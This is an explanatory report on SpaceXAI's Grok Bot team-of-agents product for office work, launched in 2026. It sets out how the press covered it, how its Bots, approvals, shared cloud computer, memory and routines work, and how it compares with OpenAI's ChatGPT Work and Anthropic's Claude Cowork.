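# Grok Bot against OpenAI's and Anthropic's agent products in 2026

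## What did SpaceXAI launch in August 2026, and why did the press call it a challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic?

Grok Bot is a team of AI agents for office work from SpaceXAI, the AI unit of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. SpaceXAI released it in beta on 11 August 2026 to subscribers of three paid plans and opened a waiting list for larger companies. Customers message a named agent, which SpaceXAI calls a Bot, much as they would message a colleague. The Bot signs in to the customer's inbox, sales database or accounting software and works there from a cloud computer, which keeps running after the customer closes their laptop. OpenAI and Anthropic were already selling agents for office work, and most reporters treated the launch as Musk's reply to them. SpaceXAI was called xAI earlier in the year and became SpaceXSI in October 2026.

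### Agents, and how they reach other software

A chatbot answers questions one at a time, while an agent takes on a task, plans the steps, carries them out with software tools and checks the results as it goes. Companies will pay much more for an agent, and Tom's Guide used this to explain the price SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to pay for Cursor, a maker of coding agents. Its article, *SpaceX just spent $60 billion on Cursor*, described the deal as a bet that the industry was moving past chatbots.

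To be useful in an office, an agent needs access to the programs where the work is done. Suppose an invoice arrives by email and someone must enter it in an accounting system. If that system has an API (an interface through which one program sends requests directly to another), the agent can send a structured request to create a bill for a given supplier and amount, and receive a structured reply, without using a screen. The system's maker decides which requests the API accepts, so the agent can do only what those requests allow.

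The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, is a shared standard for linking AI agents to services. A service describes its tools in the MCP format, and any agent that supports the format can call them, so developers don't have to write a new link for each pairing of agent and service. A ready-made link of this kind, such as one to Gmail or Slack, is called a connector.

With computer use, the agent operates a program through its screen instead of an API. The agent's software sends a screenshot to the AI model, which returns an action such as a click or typed text. The software performs the action and takes another screenshot, repeating these steps until the invoice is in the system. This works on programs that have no API, since the agent needs only a login and a screen, as a human employee would. However, a redesigned page or an unexpected pop-up can disrupt the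 agent in cases where a direct API request would have worked.

Grok Bot uses connectors and MCP where they exist and computer use everywhere else, according to *Introducing Grok Bot*, the launch post from Cursor, the coding company that SpaceX was buying.

### The three companies

OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Musk helped found it in 2015 and left its board in 2018, according to Fortune's (2023) report on the launch of Grok, the chatbot from his then-new company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, moved into general office work when it launched Cowork on 12 January 2026, seven months before Grok Bot. Cowork let Claude read, edit and create files in a folder on the user's computer without step-by-step prompts, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026).

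SpaceXAI was the youngest of the three and the weakest business. McIntyre (2026), in *Grok Was Always Going To Cripple SpaceX*, reported that it lost $6.4 billion the previous year on revenue of $3.2 billion, while its parent company, SpaceX, had almost $19 billion in revenue. Well before anyone outside had used Grok Bot, SpaceX was also earning money from one of its rivals, Anthropic. According to *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader* (eWEEK), SpaceX's stock-market filing showed that Anthropic had agreed to pay about $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029. Either side could leave on 90 days' notice. The payments come to about $15 billion a year, more than four times what SpaceXAI had taken in from its own products and services the year before.

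*Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that on 9 July Musk said he had been "clearly wrong" about Anthropic and that no company had released a model as good as its Mythos and Fable. Earlier in the year, though, he had suggested that the ranking could change, pointing out that SpaceXAI was much younger than OpenAI and Anthropic.

### From a coding agent to Grok Bot

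SpaceXAI's trouble with agents began in programming, the first agent work that customers paid for. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (April 2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said that some SpaceX engineers were slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools did it better, and that some employees in the AI division itself were coding with Claude. The sources are unnamed, but their account is specific and fits what Musk said publicly three months later.

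The company released its first coding agent, Grok Build, in May. Tech Edition reported in *xAI launches Grok Build coding agent amid growing competition* that several co-founders and senior staff had left, and that Musk had said he was rebuilding the company "from the foundations up".

In June, days after listing on Nasdaq, SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere, the company behind the AI code editor Cursor, for $60 billion in shares. By early June, Cursor's revenue was running at around $4 billion a year, about double the February rate, and nearly two-thirds of the Fortune 500 used it, according to The Next Web's *Cursor is building a Claude Cowork rival*, from July. Many of those customers had chosen Cursor because it was neutral, letting them send each task to Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini or Cursor's own model. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said this choice would remain central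 to the product. The Next Web pointed out that every task sent to a rival's model would now be revenue leaving Musk's companies.

Grok 4.5, the first model that SpaceXAI and Cursor built together, came out on 8 July. SpaceXAI pitched it more for coding and agentic work than for consumer chat (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). An internal memo obtained by The Information described the model as competitive in some respects with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (Constantin, *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*, 2026). Musk publicly called it "roughly comparable" to the older Opus 4.7 but much faster. Martin Peers, writing in The Information, welcomed the release as a sign that SpaceXAI was still trying to build an ordinary AI business, and added that it was "late to the party".

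Cursor had been testing the office agent internally since late June. The Information reported in July that the general-purpose agent, code-named Sand, was being developed to answer emails and texts, handle spreadsheets and organise documents. Work on it reportedly began in April, when Cursor started renting computing power from SpaceXAI. It would be Cursor's first product for people who do not write code. That same July, Anthropic had extended Cowork to mobile and the web on the 7th, and OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Work, its own agent for office tasks, on the 9th.

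In *马斯克押注AI代理赛道，SpaceX AI推出Grok Bot，对标Anthropic与OpenAI*, the Wallstreetcn reporter 龙 wrote on 12 August, citing The Information, that Sand had become Grok Bot, and added that Cursor had told its employees about the new brand. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) says instead that "we" built an internal prototype which then "took off across the company", and it mentions neither Sand nor the purchase. Both versions can be true, since the companies were merging. The launch details suggest that Cursor played a large part, as it published its own launch post, two of the three eligible plans were Cursor plans, and customers signed in through Cursor's login system.

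The purchase's closing date is less clear. Wallstreetcn reported that SpaceX had told staff the deal could close as early as the week of the launch. Later in August, InfoQ reported in *SpaceXAI Launches Grok Bot for Autonomous AI Agents* that it had closed shortly before the launch. Either way, Grok Bot was the first general office product to come out of the combination.

### What the August coverage claimed

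SpaceXAI's announcement of Grok Bot did not mention OpenAI or Anthropic. The closest it came to challenging competitors was a remark that "other AI tools" may require users to set up workflows first, while a Bot needs only a message. Reporters interpreted the launch as a challenge to the two companies, and some gave much better reasons than others.

Bloomberg supplied the most widely copied version, which appeared in Malaysia the next day as The Star's *SpaceXAI unveils Grok bot to work like a team of AI agents* (2026). Bloomberg said that Musk had fallen behind in agents and that Grok Bot was his latest attempt to keep pace with Anthropic and OpenAI. As support, it cited the sequence of the May coding agent, the Cursor agreement and Grok 4.5, along with SpaceXAI's efforts to persuade banks and investment firms to adopt Grok. The report is good evidence that SpaceXAI was behind and trying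 to catch up, but it doesn't show how much Grok Bot narrowed the gap, because it didn't compare Grok Bot with any particular rival product.

Other outlets reused that report. NDTV's *SpaceXAI Unveils Grok Bot To Work Like A Team Of AI Agents* is the same text, with a note that the site's staff had not edited it. The Chinese portal ifeng (凤凰网) told the same facts far more dramatically in *马斯克AI掉队后疯狂反扑，Grok Bot组队硬刚OpenAI* (2026), whose headline begins "Musk's AI furiously counterattacks after falling behind". Bloomberg had mentioned that Altman recently discussed cooperating agents with lawmakers in Washington, and ifeng presented this as evidence that a direct clash over teams of agents was now unavoidable. These articles count as one source for how firmly the press held the "catching up" view.

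Wallstreetcn also relied on Bloomberg, but it added Musk's promise on X to widen the test once SpaceXAI had fixed basic problems and released its next model, Grok 4.6. It also included reactions from users. The system had failed to recognise one subscriber's plan, and another user asked whether Grok Bot was the same thing as ChatGPT Work or Claude Cowork, a question the launch reports largely left unanswered.

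CNN Chile went further than Bloomberg in the headline of *Grok Bot* (2026), which states that SpaceXAI presented the product "para competir con OpenAI y Anthropic" (to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic). The article itself credits Bloomberg and makes the milder claim that Musk wanted to recover lost ground. It gives no other evidence of SpaceXAI's purpose.

The strongest argument for calling the launch a challenge comes from The Next Web. Its *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work* recalled the site's July article on Sand, an agent meant to compete with Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work, and observed that Grok Bot had entered the same market. The reporting on Sand's purpose came before SpaceXAI's publicity and does not depend on it. But it does rely on The Information's account, and an intent to compete doesn't make a product competitive. Weatherbed's *Grok is now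 an AI 'teammate' you can assign work*, in The Verge, named the same two products and added Microsoft's Copilot Tasks, which shows that the field extended beyond SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

InfoQ distinguished Grok Bot from Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which serve mainly programmers, and placed it closer to general-purpose agents that work across many applications. It found Grok Bot distinctive for combining agents that persist between tasks, memory for workflows and coordination among several agents in a consumer product. The comparison is fair but limited, because it leaves out Cowork and ChatGPT Work, the rivals' agents for office staff, which are harder to distinguish from Grok Bot.

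Constellation Research, in *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant*, likened Grok Bot to a "user friendly OpenClaw", referring to the open-source agent. On this view, SpaceXAI was betting on ease of use rather than a new capability, with a low learning curve and a simple way to run several Bots under a manager. Constellation also raised two points that most reporters omitted. SpaceXAI did not appear to have disclosed which AI models Grok Bot ran on, and it had evidently given early access to some people, who "not surprisingly" posted glowing reviews.

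### What reporters found out and what they passed on

Almost everything in the August reports about Grok Bot's abilities comes from SpaceXAI. The stories of Bots finding sales leads overnight and pulling receipts out of email are the company's accounts of its own offices. Bloomberg and most of the other outlets attributed them to the company. Wallstreetcn also reprinted testimonials, including one from Bennett in sales, who felt two to three times more efficient because the Bot worked without his checking it. Bennett, identified only by his first name, was praising his employer's product, and a gain that comes from not checking the work is little evidence that the work was right. None of the launch reports describes a trial by the reporter.

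Press coverage also got some details wrong. Both launch posts describe one cloud computer that a customer's Bots share, and Cursor warned users to treat any login placed on it as available to all of them. But eWEEK's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026) said each Bot gets its own computer, and so did The Next Web. The Next Web also described the agents as running "without APIs", though they use connectors wherever they can. The error about separate computers matters more, because it wrongly implies that the Bots are isolated from one another.

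eWEEK did, on the other hand, check the announcement for what was missing. SpaceXAI already offered business customers of Grok such controls as audit tools and role-based access, and eWEEK found that the launch materials did not establish which of them applied to the Grok Bot beta.

Most of what reporters established independently of the launch concerns the months before it. SpaceXAI's own staff had preferred Claude for coding, Cursor was testing an office agent by late June, and people following the project understood it as an answer to Cowork and ChatGPT Work. These findings about the company's history and aims explain why the press used the word "rival" so quickly.

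### The sceptics

Other coverage judged Musk's AI business as a whole. *Musk Loses The AI Race* (McIntyre, 2026), published by the financial site 24/7 Wall St. on 31 August, suggested that his AI ambitions might be dragging down both the rocket business and the Starlink satellite network. McIntyre had already declared on 23 June, seven weeks before the launch, that Grok had lost its chance to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and even Microsoft. He based that judgment on losses and spending, which a new beta for existing subscribers could hardly have changed by the end of August, so the later article should not be read as a verdict on Grok Bot after three weeks of use.

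The site had also published a more optimistic article on 12 August, Terzo's *SpaceX Just Unveiled Grok 4.6. Musk Calls it "Objectively #1" In AI* (2026), whose headline went on to warn of possible trouble for Anthropic and OpenAI. The optimism was about Grok 4.6, a model that came out the same week as Grok Bot and had at least been tested by outsiders. *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (Axios, 2026) reported that Grok 4.6 scored about even with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max and just behind Anthropic's Fable 5 Max on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of tests of AI models. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, told Axios that he still would not say Musk's company had caught up with either rival.

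A model's score on such an index does not show how well an agent built around it will perform, especially when the seller has not said which model the agent uses. Opinion of SpaceXAI also remained unsettled after August. By 24 November, another 24/7 Wall St. article, *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026), had suggested that, by Musk's own measure of revenue per AI chip, SpaceX's smartest move might be to help its rivals win.

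## How does Grok Bot work?

A customer gives Grok Bot a job by sending a message, and the Bot then does most of the work on a computer in Cursor's cloud. SpaceXAI's launch-day documentation suggests a first job that goes through every stage. The user asks a Bot to pull the week's list of prospects from Salesforce, a customer database, and skip anyone already receiving a series of sales messages. The user also asks it to research the top five accounts on the web and in the company's own tools, find the right contacts, and draft emails and LinkedIn messages in the user's style, ready to approve by the next morning.

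### From the message to the finished drafts

At launch, users could send this message from a Mac, a Windows computer or an iPhone and continue the same conversation on any of them. Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot*, the fullest manual from the first weeks, advises users to state the result they want, what the Bot may change and where it must stop. Instructions for one job go in the message, while permanent rules, such as never contacting a customer without approval, go in the Bot's description, which applies to all its work.

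The Bot works on a virtual machine in the cloud, which has a browser, a command line for running programs and a file system. The phone and desktop apps only handle chat, review and approvals. Files and logins stay on the virtual machine from one job to the next. The user can watch the Bot click and type in a live view, or send a new message to redirect it. "Stop now" ends the work at once but does not undo what the Bot has already done. The user's own laptop is separate from the virtual machine, and by default the Bot must ask before running each command there.

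The Bot would normally use a connector to search Slack for news of the five accounts. The user picks Slack from a catalogue and signs in on Slack's own login page, in their own browser. Slack then issues a token, which lets outside software act on the account, and Cursor keeps the token on its servers. The Bot can request a search through Cursor's connector service without receiving the token. *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity* (McAteer, 2026), an account of five days with Grok Bot for the newsletter Latent Space, describes connecting the social network X this way, with no configuration files or API credentials to paste. McAteer also set up a Bot that checked a helpdesk for new support tickets every fifteen minutes.

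If a service has no connector, the Bot opens its website in the cloud computer's browser. In the launch version, the Bot gave the user control of the screen when it reached a login page. The user typed the password and any one-time code, then handed control back, and the Bot continued through computer use. According to Cursor, the Bot neither typed nor saw the password. The user also took over for payment checks and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors.

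The Bot can reach many more services through the browser than through the connectors, but some sites block automation and others end a session after a short time. If the customer database logs the Bot out at two in the morning, the drafts may have to wait until the user wakes up and signs in again.

SpaceXAI later made these interruptions rarer. By 12 November, according to SpaceXAI's *Use the computer and apps*, a Bot first tried a login saved in Vault, Grok Bot's password store. If it found none, it tried a connected password manager and then asked the user to fill in a secure form. Passwords from Vault or the form are entered into the page without the Bot seeing them. Users still have to take over for some steps, including company single sign-on and any CAPTCHA the Bot cannot solve.

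The sales job asks only for drafts, but many jobs end with an action such as sending a message or paying a bill. Before such an action, Grok Bot may reach an approval step, where it must stop until a person allows the action. The conversation shows the proposed action and its details, and the user can allow it once, deny it or always allow similar actions, as SpaceXAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* explained in October. A separate AI model called Auto Review checks actions before they run and decides which ones need permission. Users can add rules in plain language, such as asking before any external email, and a rule to ask overrides a rule to allow. SpaceXAI warns against relying on Auto Review alone because its decisions are a model's judgments.

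A request for approval waits indefinitely if the work began in a chat with the user. If a scheduled job or another Bot started the work, an unanswered request expires and the action does not run. The time limit was about ten minutes in October, and SpaceXAI had extended it to thirty by late November. A Bot that needs permission in the middle of the night therefore usually can't go ahead unless the user has already allowed that kind of action.

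The next morning the user finds the results in the conversation, as files or cards they can preview and comment on. Cursor suggests asking the Bot for source links, a short log of its actions and a list of anything it could not verify, and asking it to separate the facts it found from its assumptions. In the sales job, this would let the user check why the Bot chose a contact before writing to that person.

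### How Bots divide a job

Each Bot has a name, a role and its own conversation with the user. Cursor advises creating another Bot when a job has a distinct goal, set of tools, schedule or limit on what the Bot may do alone. An account can hold up to 50 Bots and group chats combined.

SpaceXAI reported at launch that its employees often created their own "chief of staff" Bot to coordinate specialist Bots for areas such as expenses, recruiting and the inbox. The user gives the chief of staff a task, and it divides the work among the specialists and asks the user about anything that needs a person's judgment. SpaceXAI's designers wrote in September that they saw this arrangement emerge as people added more Bots and grew tired of checking each one.

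Bots pass work to each other by sending messages. The receiving Bot wakes, handles the request and can reply later, while the sender works on something else. The user can see the exchange. For a project that needs several Bots at once, the user can put two to six of them in a group chat and either address one by name or let them decide which one should answer. In Cursor's example, one Bot gathers sources, another writes a draft and a third checks the draft against the sources.

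In SpaceXAI's own example, an engineering Bot reproduces a software bug by operating the product's interface, files a ticket and hands the fix to a debugging Bot. The two Bots use the same cloud computer, so the debugging Bot can open the screenshots and logs that the engineering Bot saved in a shared folder, and it can reach the ticket system without a new login. SpaceXAI did not report how often such fixes worked or how much an engineer had to correct.

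Adding Bots does not always speed up a job. Cursor warns that parallel handoffs create duplicate work and noisy updates, and recommends giving each stage a single owner. TMTPost's *Grok Bot大升级，AI同事开始抢活干*, a Chinese report from 12 November, describes a Reddit user who had built 21 Bots, including a general manager, four researchers, an auditor and one to watch costs. The user was fairly happy with the work but suspected the Bots were using up much of the allowance by messaging each other and rereading the team's rules, and asked whether two or three Bots would do better. This is one person's guess, but it is plausible because every reply between Bots counts towards the customer's usage, according to SpaceXAI's *Message and collaborate*. No setting turns those messages off, so customers have to tell the Bots to stop.

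### Does each Bot have its own computer?

SpaceXAI has been inconsistent about whether Bots share a computer. Its launch post said that Bots "share a computer of their own". A single page of its launch-day documentation said both that each Bot runs on a cloud machine and that all of a user's Bots share one. Two SpaceXAI posts published on 3 September, *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) and *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026), described each Bot as having its own computer, as some press reports had in August.

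According to the technical documentation, each user has one computer, which all of that user's Bots share. Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise*, online by 2 September, specifies one Firecracker microVM per user, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system core and memory that keeps one customer's work apart from another's. Constellation Research had reported the day after launch that the isolation was per user, and McAteer wrote after five days of use that every Bot shared the same files, browser sessions and logins. SpaceXAI's documentation still described a shared computer in late November.

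Each Bot has its own screen on that computer, so several Bots can click through different websites at once. Each Bot can run only one such task at a time. The September posts may have meant this by "its own computer", but a reader would reasonably take the phrase to mean a separate machine.

The Bots in a user's "team" share login sessions and files instead of having separate accounts. If the user signs in to a bank's website for an expenses Bot, a recruiting Bot can use that session too, which is a serious risk for a business. Deleting the expenses Bot doesn't sign the user out of the bank. Sharing also makes handoffs easy, since the next Bot doesn't need a new login or a copy of the files.

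People outside the team may not be able to tell the Bots apart either. Bots act as the signed-in user and have no identity of their own, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot security*, from October. A message any Bot posts through the Slack connector appears under the user's name. To keep one Bot's work and logins truly separate, a company has to give that Bot its own Cursor user account, as SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* advised in November.

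### What a Bot remembers

The Bots share a computer, and tools are available across the whole account, but each Bot has its own memory. SpaceXAI's designers kept memory separate because they reasoned that a legal Bot may need the history of a dispute while a finance Bot needs years of financial records, and that one large memory would make it harder to give each Bot what was relevant. If a user duplicates a Bot to cover another region, the copy has the original's instructions but none of its conversations or learned memory.

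A Bot stores stable preferences, important facts and summaries of earlier work, so it doesn't need to reread every old message. In the sales job, it might store the user's preferred tone and the reason for rejecting a certain kind of prospect. Cursor warns against relying on memory for anything that changes, such as a contact's current job, and advises asking the Bot to reopen the source before an important decision.

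In its September manual, Cursor also told users to keep safety limits in the Bot's description, not in its memory. By 12 November, SpaceXAI's *Frequently asked questions* instead told users to ask each Bot to remember its limits and to add approval rules for actions such as sending or deleting. The approval rules apply even if the Bot's summary of an old conversation leaves something out.

Bots have separate memories, but information can still pass between them through group chats, handoffs and saved files, which other Bots can read. By November, all of a user's Bots also shared a few basic facts, such as the user's name and time zone.

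Grok Bot presents one continuing conversation, and McAteer liked not having to manage it. With Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, McAteer still had to think about when to start a new thread and about the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. McAteer noted that Grok Bot may still have the same limits, so it may not use all of a long conversation shown on the screen.

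### Teaching a Bot a routine

A user who wants the prospect drafts every Monday can turn the job into a routine, a saved workflow that the Bot can run again. According to SpaceXAI's launch post, the user asks the Bot to follow along once, and the Bot then takes corrections and runs the job alone. SpaceXAI's *Skills and routines*, published with the launch, gives a longer procedure.

The user opens the Bot's computer, chooses "Teach a task", describes the intended result and performs the work once in the browser. Grok Bot records the screen for up to ten minutes, without sound, and turns the recording into a "skill", SpaceXAI's name for a reusable set of instructions. The user reviews the instructions, tries them on a safe example and then tells one Bot when to run them. SpaceXAI released the recording feature gradually, so some customers had to write out the steps instead.

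SpaceXAI calls the first version of a skill a draft, because one demonstration leaves a lot out. A Bot can see that the user skipped a prospect but may not learn why, or what to do if the prospect list fails to load. The user has to add these rules and say when the Bot must ask permission. If the user corrects the instructions, later runs use the corrected version.

A routine can run on a schedule or start after an event, such as a Slack message containing a certain phrase. By 19 November, SpaceXAI had added incoming email and signals from other software as triggers. The company recommends testing a routine after every change, but a test run does real work and can change files or contact outside services. SpaceXAI also recommends automating the preparation first and requiring approval before a routine sends, buys or deletes anything. This advice is much more cautious than the launch testimonial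 from Bennett in sales, who had shown a Bot a workflow once and now trusted it "to run forever".

A Bot can hold up to 50 routines, and the app keeps a record of each routine's 20 most recent runs. SpaceXAI advises retesting a routine whenever a website or connector changes. Grok Bot may pause routines if the user has been away for a long time and doesn't answer when it asks whether to continue.

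### Who chooses the AI model?

Grok Bot has a model router, software that decides which AI model handles a given task. SpaceXAI said little about this at launch. In October, the company stated in its security documentation that Cursor managed the selection, that customers could not choose the model themselves, and that the mix of models and suppliers could change.

SpaceXAI described the router more fully on 12 November. For each task, the router uses the model it predicts will produce the best outcome. That model may be SpaceXAI's own or another company's, and the choice can change from one request to the next. By then, the outside models included Anthropic's Opus 5.5. SpaceXAI did not explain how the router makes its predictions.

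Grok Bot offers the variety of models that drew many customers to Cursor's code editor, but it doesn't let users choose among them. This gives beginners less to learn, but makes it harder for a business to find out why a routine that worked one day failed the next. In October, usage analytics still showed which model had served each request. By mid-November, they listed only "Grok Bot usage", with no model or provider named.

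### Why the interface shows so little

Grok Bot's sidebar lists Bots, whereas most chatbots list past conversations. SpaceXAI's designers explained in September that listing conversations suits single questions, because people rarely return to old conversations, but an agent with a continuing responsibility needs a permanent place on the screen. They also considered dashboards, assignment boards and controls for handing work over, but decided that each would give the user more coordinating to do.

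Grok Bot's designers had more trouble deciding how much of the computer to show. They tried a floating window, a view beside the conversation, a pop-up and a full-screen view. The more prominent they made the computer, the more the product encouraged people to supervise it. In the final design, an icon turns purple while the computer is active, and the user can open a small preview or take over the full screen when the Bot needs help.

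When the designers showed a Bot's current step in writing, people wanted to see the other steps as well. User research suggested that people mainly wanted reassurance that the Bot was still working and on the right track. The final version therefore shows activity through the movement of the Bot's avatar, and the user can hover over the avatar to read the current action.

This suits a product that people buy to save time, but a moving avatar shows only that the Bot is active, not whether it has opened the wrong customer's record. A user who stops watching, as the design intends, will usually catch such an error only at an approval step or in the finished work, so the source links and action log that Cursor recommends become important.

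### What changed by November

SpaceXAI's list of announcements gives 28 September as the release date of Team Bots, while TMTPost gives 26 September. Before then, each Bot worked for only one person. A Team Bot serves several employees, who can talk to it privately or bring it into Slack. In a private chat, it usually works on the employee's own cloud computer and uses that person's connected accounts after asking. In Slack channels and group chats, it uses a separate computer of its own, which matches SpaceXAI's earlier claim that a Bot has its own computer.

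Bots became more independent in October. From 2 October, according to TMTPost's timeline, a user's main Bot offered to take on tasks it had noticed, though it had to ask before starting. From 11 October, Bots could have their own email address and make authorised purchases. Later that month, users could also hand a post on X to their Bot by tagging the Bot.

Version 1.0 followed in November. The date of 2 November sometimes given for it is probably wrong, because SpaceXAI's list of announcements still had no entry for 1.0 on 3 November. TMTPost reported on 12 November that 1.0 had come out early that morning Beijing time, which was still 11 November in the United States. TMTPost's date for Team Bots was slightly off, but that report looked back several weeks, whereas its report on 1.0 was same-day news.

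With 1.0, Bots could join calls on Google Meet, Zoom and Microsoft Teams, follow the discussion, answer questions in the text chat and write up the tasks afterwards. Team Bots could also work inside Microsoft Teams. When a Team Bot learned a new method from an ordinary member, its owner or an administrator now had to approve it before the Bot shared it with everyone. TMTPost pointed out that many of the abilities promoted with 1.0 had already appeared during the beta. SpaceXAI claimed that the new version was more reliable at using websites and signing in, but it published no overall success rate.

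## What agent products did OpenAI and Anthropic offer at the time?

When Grok Bot appeared on 11 August 2026, an office worker who paid OpenAI or Anthropic could already hand over a job, close the laptop and come back to finished work. OpenAI sold this as ChatGPT Work and Anthropic as Claude Cowork, and both had started running jobs in the cloud only that July. Each company also sold agents for large organisations, which usually needed engineers to set them up. In mid-August the products compared as follows:

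| Product | Where the agent ran | Websites without a connector | Several agents on one job |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT workspace agents | OpenAI's cloud | No browser announced | Not announced |
| ChatGPT Work | OpenAI's cloud, or the user's computer through the desktop app | Yes, in both places | Yes, temporary sub-agents |
| OpenAI Presence | A platform that OpenAI manages | No browser announced | Not announced |
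| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's cloud by default where available, otherwise the user's computer | Yes, but only through the user's computer | One Claude per task, perhaps with sub-agents |
| Claude Managed Agents | Anthropic's cloud or the customer's servers | Depended on the developer's tools | Yes, a lead agent with specialists |

### Workspace agents

OpenAI introduced workspace agents on 22 April for teams that repeat the same work every week. According to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), an employee describes the workflow or uploads a file about it. ChatGPT then drafts the steps, connects the tools, adds any reusable instructions and tests the result. The employee shares the agent with colleagues, who can use and correct it in ChatGPT or a Slack channel. In April the agents were a research preview on the Business, Enterprise, Edu and Teachers plans.

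The agents run in OpenAI's cloud, so they can work on a schedule while the team is offline. Each has a memory and a workspace for files and code. OpenAI's accountants built one that prepares parts of the month-end close, including journal entries and reconciliations, and attaches the inputs and control totals that a reviewer needs. Its sales team built another that collects call notes and account research and leaves draft emails in the salesperson's inbox. The sales agent's work is similar to the first job SpaceXAI suggested for Grok Bot in August.

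Ankur Bhatt, who works in AI engineering at the software company Rippling, said in OpenAI's announcement that a similar agent had taken over work that sales staff used to spend five or six hours a week on. He did not say how often the staff had to correct its briefings.

OpenAI described agents that use connected apps and run code, but did not mention a browser or agents handing work to each other. Without a browser, a team would probably have had to keep placing orders by hand with any supplier that took them only through its own website. Several people could share one agent, which was new, whereas each Bot in Grok Bot served a single person until late September.

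OpenAI meant workspace agents to succeed GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that it had offered since 2023, and promised an easy way to convert GPTs into workspace agents. But in its September *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), OpenAI told companies to move their GPTs to plugins instead. On 29 September, it added team tasks, another way for colleagues to maintain recurring work together.

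### ChatGPT Work

ChatGPT Work, launched on 9 July, takes on longer jobs for one person. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes an agent that can stay with a project for hours and return finished documents, spreadsheets, slides or small websites. It launched with GPT-5.6, a model OpenAI released the same day, and uses the technology behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user states the result they want, and the agent breaks the job into steps. The user can watch, answer questions, redirect the work and approve important actions.

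In VentureBeat's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Work, a cloud-based AI agent*, Ty Geri, an OpenAI product manager who helped build ChatGPT Work, described using it to arrange testing sessions for new features before the launch. The agent searched Slack, GitHub and shared documents for the four people who had contributed most to each feature, looked for times when they were free and scheduled ten sessions. Geri estimated that doing this by hand would have taken at least 30 minutes. This modest saving is easier to believe than Geri's other claim, that three months of product work now took a week.

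In *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, Shlok (2026) examined the product from the outside about three weeks after its launch. ChatGPT Work reaches services such as Slack through plugins, which can contain connectors, most of them built on MCP, and skills that teach the agent a procedure. The Sales plugin, for example, combined 20 skills with connections to 29 apps, including Salesforce and Slack.

The plugin directory held more than 1,000 entries by then, but ChatGPT Work never suggested one that the user had not installed. When Shlok asked for flights and hotels, the agent searched the web instead of turning to the travel plugins in the directory. It did not offer the Expedia plugin even after Shlok mentioned Expedia.

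With Scheduled Tasks, a user can have the agent do something once, repeat it at set times or watch for a change. A standalone task opens a new conversation from a saved prompt each time, which suits a daily briefing. A task attached to an existing conversation resumes it with its context intact, which suits monitoring a long-running operation. At the end of July, Shlok could set up attached tasks in the desktop app but not on the web.

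OpenAI had also advertised tasks that start when an event occurs. Enterprise and Edu customers had to wait until 25 August for tasks triggered directly by a new Gmail message, a Slack message or GitHub activity, according to OpenAI. Administrators had to turn the feature on first.

### Was ChatGPT Work's computer always on?

Geri told VentureBeat on 10 July that ChatGPT Work was "a virtual machine in the cloud that's always on for you", available "across all of our paid tiers", but both claims need qualifying.

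By mid-August, most paying customers could use ChatGPT Work on the web and mobile. OpenAI's release notes exclude Go, the cheapest plan, which OpenAI's *Codex manual* lists as paid. Plus and Business customers received the cloud version a few days after the launch. Enterprise and Edu workspaces had a two-week preview in which it was off by default.

Shlok found that "always on" does not mean a single machine runs the whole time. OpenAI saves the user's workspace to storage and restores it to an isolated virtual machine when there is work to do. A Pro customer's machine had 8 processors, 20 GB of memory and a 64 GB disk, while a Plus customer's had 14 GB of memory.

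For most office work, this is equivalent to a permanent machine, since the files are kept and scheduled tasks run with the laptop shut. The difference could matter to someone who wants a program to keep running between tasks, as some people do with the open-source agent OpenClaw on a computer they never turn off.

Geri also called the cloud machine "a very unique aspect" of the product. Anthropic had announced a cloud version of Cowork three days earlier, but was starting with subscribers to its Max plan. OpenAI's advantage that week was that more customers could use its agent.

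Each task has its own working folder in the saved workspace, which the agent returns to when the user continues that task. To find something from another task, the agent normally has to use ChatGPT's own services, which include a search tool for past conversations and a file store called the Library.

So if one task changes a file in the Library, an older task that had already copied the file continues with the old version. The agent also starts each task with ChatGPT's stored profile of the user, which the agent can't edit. Shlok guessed that OpenAI separated files, conversations and memories partly for safety, because an agent with free access to all of them could do more damage.

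### How ChatGPT Work used websites and the user's desktop

If a supplier accepts orders only through its website, ChatGPT Work, when running in the cloud, would open the site in a Chrome browser that OpenAI hosts separately from the agent's machine. The agent can operate the page and move files between the browser and its workspace.

If the site asks for a password, the user can take over the browser, sign in and hand control back. Later tasks can use the same login, but the agent does not see the stored credentials. On the web and in the desktop app, the user can replay the browser's actions step by step. In late July the mobile app did not yet let users take over the browser, so a login page could hold up a job until the user reached a computer.

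Some websites blocked the cloud browser because it ran in a data centre. Amazon's US site blocked it, and Google Photos repeatedly timed out when Shlok asked for a copy of a shared album. Both tasks worked from Shlok's own computer. Signing in was still difficult after Grok Bot's launch. On 26 August, Reece (2026) quoted John Voorhees of the website MacStories, who had tried ChatGPT Work's new sign-in feature and found the first login screen "still too frustrating".

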